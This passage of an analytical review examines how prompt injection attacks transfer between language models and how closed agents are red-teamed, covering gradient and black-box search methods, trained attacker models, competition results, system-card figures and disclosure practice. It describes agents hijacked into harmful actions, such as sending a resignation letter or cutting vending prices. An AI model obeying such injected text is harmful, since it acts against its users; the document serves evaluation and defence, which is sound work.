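| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | – | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | – | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

Using several sources clearly helped on Gemini Pro 1.5, where the best combination reached 51.2% and the best single model 31.7%. The evidence on GPT-4 Turbo is thin. All the percentages are multiples of 1/41, so the test apparently used 41 requests, and the rise from 12.2% to 22.0% means an increase from five requests to nine. Nurlanov and colleagues attribute this increase to adding models with different tokenizers. But the two combinations have the same number of models and differ only in which Llama they include, and swapping the Llama lowered the rates on the other two recipients.

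The paper's main results, 82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2%, use the better combination for each recipient. An attacker would have to try both combinations on the closed model to learn which is better. Each request also got up to 20 different strings, all already successful on a source model, so the rates are closer to ASR@20 than to the success rate of one frozen string.

Shorter strings transferred better. Strings of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the source model, while strings of 5 to 20 tokens worked best on GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Extra tokens apparently let the search exploit more details of the source model. Evaluators preparing a transfer test should therefore try several lengths, because the best length for the source model may work poorly on the target models.

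Nobody has shown that these gains carry over to agents. Hofer and colleagues used only one source model, and suggest that optimising GCG over several could raise transfer between model families.

### Harder sources give better attacks

In the RAILS table, strings from single sources that took longer to break also transferred to GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.5 at least as well as strings from easier sources. Nurlanov and colleagues don't discuss this pattern. Vicuna took 12 steps to break on average, and its strings worked on 2 of 41 requests on Gemini. Llama 2 took 173 steps, and its strings worked on 13. The pattern doesn't hold on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and four sources are too few to establish a rule.

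Attacks on agents show the same pattern more strongly. In the competition, people wrote injections by hand and had to both carry out the attack and hide it from the user. Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful injections on all 13 models in the competition and two models from outside it.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
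| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% on rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. Many attacks also failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten, because agents' behaviour varies from run to run, so the 44% figure understates how well attacks transfer. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that beating a well-defended model requires exploiting a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, one that other models share.

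Two features of the data probably exaggerate the effect. Only 44 attacks came from Opus, and in the main rounds competitors broke it in just 13 of 37 scenarios. If every model is easy to break in those scenarios, attacks from them will transfer well whatever their quality. Competitors could also adapt an injection that worked on one model for use on another. Some attacks credited to Opus may therefore have started on weaker models, where their success would be unsurprising. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same scenario would remove the first problem.

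The two added models avoid the second problem, because no competitor could have adapted an attack to them. The full set of attacks succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 35% on Kimi K2 without its thinking mode. Both are closely related to models in the competition, so they aren't entirely new targets. Even so, the 16% rate on Gemini 3 Pro is about twice the highest rate that GCG strings from Qwen3-4B achieved on any closed model, 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

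The equivalent figure for Opus is 2.5%, but that includes attacks that came from Opus and were rerun on it. At least 22 of the roughly 67 successes must come from those 44 attacks, so attacks from other models succeeded at most 1.7% of the time. A transfer rate should exclude the source model's own results, particularly when the recipient is robust enough that a few dozen attacks can change the figure.

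### Transfer to newer agents

DTap's ready-made attacks provide transfer results for models released in 2026. Chen and colleagues optimised the attacks against one stand-in agent and then ran them on others, including agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Another AI agent wrote and refined the attacks without using gradients. Indirect injections succeeded 55.7% of the time on agents built with Google's development kit, which were the most vulnerable to them. Attacks on Claude Code, the most robust agent in the study, succeeded about 25% of the time.

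These rates are much higher than those for GCG strings, but the attackers were also stronger. They could plant text in tool descriptions and skills as well as in ordinary content, and people reviewed the finished attacks for quality. The results show that a fixed set of readable attacks can work on agents it was not optimised against, but not how much of the difference in rates comes from the wording and how much from the additional places where attackers could plant text.

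Reinforcement learning may also produce injections that transfer. Hofer and colleagues describe AutoInject, from *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), as a method that trains a model to write transferable injections and achieves high success rates on several frontier models in AgentDojo. An evaluator interpreting such a result needs to know which models supplied the training signal, because a model that gave feedback during training is a source rather than a recipient.

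### Why some injections transfer

One explanation is that different models represent the meaning of text in similar ways, so an injection that works through its meaning will work on many of them. The success of readable attacks supports this. Lian and colleagues search for short, fluent additions to a harmful request and accept any answer with the right meaning, rather than requiring a fixed output. Between open models, their additions transferred from Guanaco 7B to Vicuna 13B 79% of the time, compared with 3% for BEAST, which aims for a fixed output. The best version of their method reached 18.7% on GPT-5, where GCG and TAP scored zero.

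The 18.7% success rate on GPT-5 isn't from a fully frozen attack, because it is the best of four settings that Lian and colleagues compared on GPT-5 itself. They built the additions one, two, four or eight tokens at a time. Two, four and eight tokens gave similar rates, from 16% to 18.7%, but one token gave only 1.7%. They also derive a mathematical bound that they say guarantees transfer for coherent text. Any such guarantee must depend on assumptions that GPT-5 and its filter don't satisfy well, since more than 80% of the attacks on GPT-5 failed.

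Readability alone isn't enough either. The fake orders from authority that TAP found on Qwen3-4B are perfectly readable and mostly fail on GPT-5.

A closed product that processes images may use a published vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers. An attacker then has white-box access to that part of the product and can optimise an image against it. Wu and colleagues studied attacks through vision encoders, among others, in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. Similar designs don't guarantee transfer, however. One of Aichberger and colleagues' image patches worked on three models from a series and largely failed on a fourth.

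Another explanation for transfer is that models learn to follow instructions from similar training data, so they may acquire the same weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was in a simulation with a control panel. Together, the attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models from several companies, which suggests that the models share a weakness. But a single competitor wrote all 63, so the range of successes is partly due to one person persistently trying the same template everywhere. The finding also doesn't show whether any shared weakness comes from training data or from something else the models have in common.

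The RAILS results are a rough test of the training-data explanation. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so if the explanation is right, its strings should transfer unusually well to OpenAI's models. But when Vicuna was the only source model, its strings tied for the lowest rate on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison isn't decisive, because Vicuna was also the easiest model to break, which may have made its strings weaker.

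GCG strings may do worse than ordinary language because they are tuned to tokens specific to one model family, and another model may split the same text into different tokens. Nurlanov and colleagues measured the share of a string's tokens that stay the same when another model's tokenizer splits the text. The average was 84.0% for strings optimised on several models and 81.1% for strings optimised on a single model, a small difference compared with the gap in transfer.

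Their other measurements suggest that tokenization is not the main cause. Llama 3's vocabulary contains essentially every token that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use, while Llama 2's contains only 14% of them. Strings optimised on Llama 3 therefore reach the GPT models as almost the same tokens. Yet they did no better than Llama 2's strings on GPT-4 Turbo, at 14.6% each, and did worse on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Matching tokens are evidently not enough for transfer, though mismatched tokens may still reduce it.

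The simplest explanation for many failures is that the recipient model is hard to attack by any method. The Qwen attacks from the competition failed almost completely on the two Claude models but worked 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models. The attack text was the same in each case, so differences in the recipients' robustness must explain most of the gap in success rates.

Hofer and colleagues attribute their transfer gap to differences in architecture and training between model families, and argue that size isn't the main barrier. But their experiment can't separate the effect of family from that of robustness, because every recipient from another family was a closed commercial model, and GPT-5 resisted even the attacks that TAP optimised against it directly. Testing the same GCG strings on a weak open model from another family would help separate the two. If the strings failed there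 too, they would be specific to Qwen, but if they worked, the closed models' resistance would better explain the gap.

### What a failed transfer shows

A transferred injection gives a lower bound on the recipient's worst case, as a direct attack does, but the bound is usually much looser because the search never used the recipient's responses. On GPT-5-mini, for example, GCG injections transferred from Qwen3-4B succeeded in under 2% of trials, while Nasr and colleagues' search, run directly against the model, broke 75% of the AgentDojo pairs they tested. The two figures count different things, but the transfer result alone would not have led anyone to expect direct search to succeed so often.

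Hofer and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that needing black-box access to the target is a meaningful barrier for attackers. It is a barrier for those who can't query the closed model, but anyone with a payment card can buy access to most commercial models. For these models, the barrier is mainly the cost of the queries and the risk that the provider will notice the attempts.

A failed transfer does provide evidence about attackers who use the same source model and method and send the result without first testing it on the closed model. From the figures above, a provider might reasonably conclude that GCG strings from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model are a minor threat to GPT-5. It couldn't conclude the same about strings from a larger open model, from several models together, or from a model trained on GPT-5's outputs. Hofer and colleagues leave open whether the gap will last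 as open models approach the capabilities of closed ones.

Successful transfer is stronger evidence than failed transfer. If a frozen injection makes a closed agent send the attacker an email, the agent is vulnerable to someone who has never queried it, whether or not the evaluator knows why the injection worked. To interpret either result, readers need to know the source models, the share of injections that worked on them, the number of strings tried per task, and the success rates of a plain instruction and a direct attack on the same closed agent. The report should also give the test date and model version, because a provider can change a closed model or its filters without notice, and nobody outside the company can then repeat the test.

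## Testing closed models directly

The company that trains a closed model has its weights and could run every search described in the earlier sections, but in published tests developers have mostly used less access than that. Outside evaluators have even less access, so they rely on signals that the company's interfaces happen to reveal, on human attackers, or on the company's own figures.

### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

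*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacks its own models. In one scenario, a user mentions a passport number and later asks Gemini to summarise a calendar event. The attacker wrote the event's description and wants Gemini to copy the passport number into the shared event. The attacker doesn't know what the conversation contains, so one injection has to work on many conversations. Shi and colleagues wrote 2,000 synthetic conversations for each scenario and measured success on 500 that they hadn't used in their search for an injection.

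The study compared three search methods. TAP uses only the model's output. Its usual judge couldn't rank near misses, so the study replaced it with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the output into the attacker's tool call. The other two methods also use the probability the model assigns to that call. In Actor-Critic, one language model writes injections and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain instruction and keeps those that raise the probability.

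Google DeepMind had white-box access but ran a grey-box test. It dropped GCG, a gradient-based attack, after early tests because Beam Search was more efficient at finding injections that worked across prompts. This choice is consistent with Hofer and colleagues' finding that GCG did no worse on Qwen3-4B without its gradient.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks from these methods. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. These are the success rates of each method's best injection, optimised separately against each model:

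| Tool | Method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate over the six rows fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker would use the best method, which still succeeded 94.6% of the time on the calendar task. Beam Search, the method closest to GCG, almost stopped working, so a developer who had tested only with random-looking strings would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

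Shi and colleagues say they would also have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had reused old attacks instead of searching for new ones. On a separate set of 1,799 prompts, injections built for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

Their searches weren't always strong, though. They tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, and in 8 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method, injections optimised without the defence worked better than injections optimised against it. The rates also apply to the model alone, without the filters that Google adds to its products.

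### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker can try an injection in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns the agent's actions and its full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. One resulting injection was in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the injection and sent the user's CEO a resignation letter instead.

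Some of the attacks steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and a loss on the agent's first sentence would hardly measure that. OpenAI describes making full use of its white-box access as a long-term aim, so the attacker probably doesn't use gradients yet. The company gives no success rates for Atlas, so outsiders can't tell from the post how robust the agent is.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained alongside a group of defending models, so that each side had to keep improving. OpenAI tested it on its own copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

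OpenAI's 13% figure for humans looks low, since people in the original competition broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model there, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The lower figure may come from fewer people or fewer attempts, but the post doesn't give either number. GPT-Red's 84% is still good evidence that it is strong, because that is a high rate on scenarios unlike those in its training.

GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It developed the attack on a close simulation of the agent, then sent it to the live agent. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50 as well, and cancelled another customer's order. An attacker with a good copy of the whole system may therefore need very few attempts on the real one.

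### What the system cards report

Companies publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The table lists some recent prompt injection results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 card's comparison, which uses a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The results of OpenAI's own tests come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

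| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | An earlier Gray Swan test | 1, 10, 100 | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, without safeguards | 1, 200 | 17.8%, 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 15 | 0.5%, 5.5% |
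| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 15 | 0.2%, 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's indirect injections | Average per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's indirect injections | Average per query | 0.21% |

A single headline figure from a card is weak evidence of a model's overall robustness. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in the coding test, but in the screen test attacks succeeded in most cases within 200 attempts, even with safeguards. Another VentureBeat article says that Anthropic's multi-attempt rates come from campaigns of 200 attempts by an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. That article labels the Opus 4.5 figures as coding results, while The Decoder presents them as a general benchmark, so the card itself is needed to confirm the kind of task.

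Opus 5's failure rate of 0.2% and GPT-6 Astra's of 0.21% come from different tests, so they don't show that the two models are equally robust. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, is the only model in the table with results on both tests. It failed on 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, and Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against it 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and says this made it much more robust. But on the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol scored 20.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 20.8%. The two tests also rank OpenAI's models differently. In OpenAI's test, Sol did slightly worse than the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), while in Gray Swan's it did better than both. The Gray Swan figures call for some caution because Anthropic, a competitor, published them. Still, they suggest that training against one attacker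 can improve a model's score against that attacker far more than its general robustness. Astra's 0.21% may also overstate its general robustness, because OpenAI trained it with the same approach.

A per-query average also hides how often a persistent attacker would succeed. At 0.21% per query, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. For multi-turn jailbreaks, the Astra card reports how often the model withstands every attempt in a given budget. Reporting the same measure for indirect injection, across a range of budgets, would come closer to a worst-case result.

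The lowest figure is for Opus 5 as a browser agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, that rules out success rates above about 2.3% for this attacker on similar tasks. A better attacker, such as one trained specifically against Opus 5, might still succeed more often.

### Signals from closed interfaces

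Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model and report a training loss for the customer's examples. This loss can show roughly how likely the model is to write a chosen output, which is the information a grey-box search needs. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used these losses to guide a search for injections against two Gemini models. As a control, they repeated the search with random numbers in place of the losses.

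| Injection | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search with random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search with fine-tuning losses | 65.3% | 82.0% |

Using the losses made the attack succeed in about nine more of the 40 test cases on one model and about eight more on the other. Much of the remaining gain came from trying many versions and keeping the best, which the control did too. None of the cases involved tools. The attacker wanted outputs such as a misleading answer about a document or piece of code, or a link to a phishing site.

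All the attacks together cost less than $10, but each took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google had earlier reported success rates of 0% to 9% for automated attacks on Gemini 1.5 after 15 million queries. Google was searching for universal injections, while Labunets and colleagues optimised a new injection for each case. Google's low success rates were therefore weak evidence that attacks optimised for a single task would fail.

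The result matters because a company can withhold its weights and output probabilities and still reveal enough to guide a search. Google restricted the fine-tuning settings in April 2025, which blocked the method as published. The restriction also removed the same signal for honest evaluators and gave customers less control over training.

An attacker can also get a signal from a model's ordinary text. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that models are poor at rating how close an input comes to an attacker's goal. One model rated nearly every input 0, 5 or 95 out of 100, but it was much better at picking the closer of two inputs. When Zhang and colleagues checked its choices against its actual output scores, the inputs it wrongly accepted were mostly only slightly worse. It also missed many improvements, which slows a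 search but doesn't send it in the wrong direction.

The method needs only black-box access, so a provider can't stop it by hiding the model's numerical outputs. The provider might notice the long series of nearly identical questions, although the attacks needed only 5 to 450 queries on average. Zhang and colleagues tested injections on 56 cases adapted from AgentDojo, along with jailbreaks and altered images. In the image tests, the method worked well as a second stage after transfer. Images altered using other models fooled Claude Opus 4 in 31.6% of cases, and continuing the search on Opus itself raised this to 64.9%.

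Zhang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way, because they compare inputs more accurately. Their image results support this for Qwen, where the attack's success rate rose from 5.3% on the smallest model to 47.4% on the largest. Of the three Claude models, however, the small Haiku 3.5 had the highest rate, at 45.6%, compared with 26.3% for Opus 4.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

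Human attackers need no special signal, and in Nasr and colleagues' study they found weaknesses that automated search had missed. The largest public test of this kind is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition Dziemian and colleagues ran with Gray Swan. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for a share of $40,000 made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

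The competition had 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved tool-using agents, 15 coding agents and 8 agents that operate a screen. An attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message. A program usually checked the action and a language model checked the message. The concealment rule is realistic, since most users read only the final message, but it makes the success rates lower than they would be if only the action counted.

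Attackers could see the whole conversation before the point where their text would appear, and knew which tool call they had to cause. The site hid the models' names and listed the models in a different order for each participant, so that famous models wouldn't attract more attacks. Most models ran with their reasoning mode off.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). These rates count all attempts, including early experiments and attempts by beginners, so they measure the effort an attack takes better than they measure the worst case. If the attempts were split evenly between models, each model would have faced about 21,000. At that number, a 0.5% rate means about 100 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, and an attacker who can reuse a successful attack needs only one.

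Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation. That is reasonable for ordinary attackers, but it isn't an upper bound in the sense of *W*(*s*), because a better attacker with the same knowledge could do better, as GPT-Red apparently did against GPT-5.1. Successes on each model also kept rising in proportion to attempts, with no sign that people were running out of working attacks.

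### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue for white-box audits partly because they allow stronger attacks. White-box access would also let auditors study how a model produces its outputs and fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities. In addition, Casper and colleagues want auditors to see documents about how the company built and tested the model, and to state what access they had.

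Theft of the weights is the most serious objection. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters, train away its refusals and search for injections in private, and the company can't undo the leak. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as an interface that computes gradients without releasing the weights, or having evaluators work on the company's premises. An interface reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Fun-tuning shows how much an attacker can do with a noisy loss, and a stolen login to a gradient interface would give an attacker far more information.

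Cost is a weaker objection for a large company, though not a trivial one. Hofer and colleagues' single-task GCG test took 480 GPU-hours on a model with 4 billion parameters. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters a model uses for each token, so the same test on a model using 100 times as many would take about 48,000. The company would also have to build the interface and pay staff to run it.

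There is little evidence so far that gradients are worth this risk and expense for indirect prompt injection. Google DeepMind had access to gradients but preferred a search based on output probabilities. As far as its posts show, OpenAI built its attackers without relying on gradients. Outside evaluators would probably gain more at first from output probabilities, reasoning traces, a version of the model without filters, and permission to make hundreds of thousands of queries. All of these reveal much less than the weights do. OpenAI says reasoning traces give its attacker an advantage, but it hasn't published a comparison with and without them.

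This doesn't prove that gradients are of little use, since better algorithms than GCG now exist and nobody has published a test of them on a leading closed agent. The other uses of white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe, such as fine-tuning, don't depend on how well gradient attacks work.

### Who gets the attacks

Researchers who find a new method usually tell the affected companies before publishing. Labunets and colleagues reported theirs to Google in November 2024, about five months before the fix, and have since released their code. Zhang and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic before submitting their paper.

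A company can fix an interface by changing its settings, but fixing a model's tendency to follow a certain kind of message requires retraining the model or adding a filter. The same message may also work on competitors' models. In the competition, the attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on every other model too, so publishing them would have put users of all those models at risk.

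Dziemian and colleagues therefore gave each participating company only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. They gave the full set to two government bodies that test AI systems, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). These bodies can use it to compare companies and check whether old attacks still work on new models, but the data gives them no access to any model's weights or internal workings.

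The public release includes the test environments and the 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on no closed model. It leaves out the other attacks, so outsiders can test their own attacks but can't check the published rates. Dziemian and colleagues partly make up for this by offering to run the full set against other people's models on request.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company, separate from the models it deploys. Google DeepMind, by contrast, published sample injections from each of its attack methods after training Gemini 2.5 to resist them. This still carried some risk, because some injections built for the older model also worked on Gemini 2.5.
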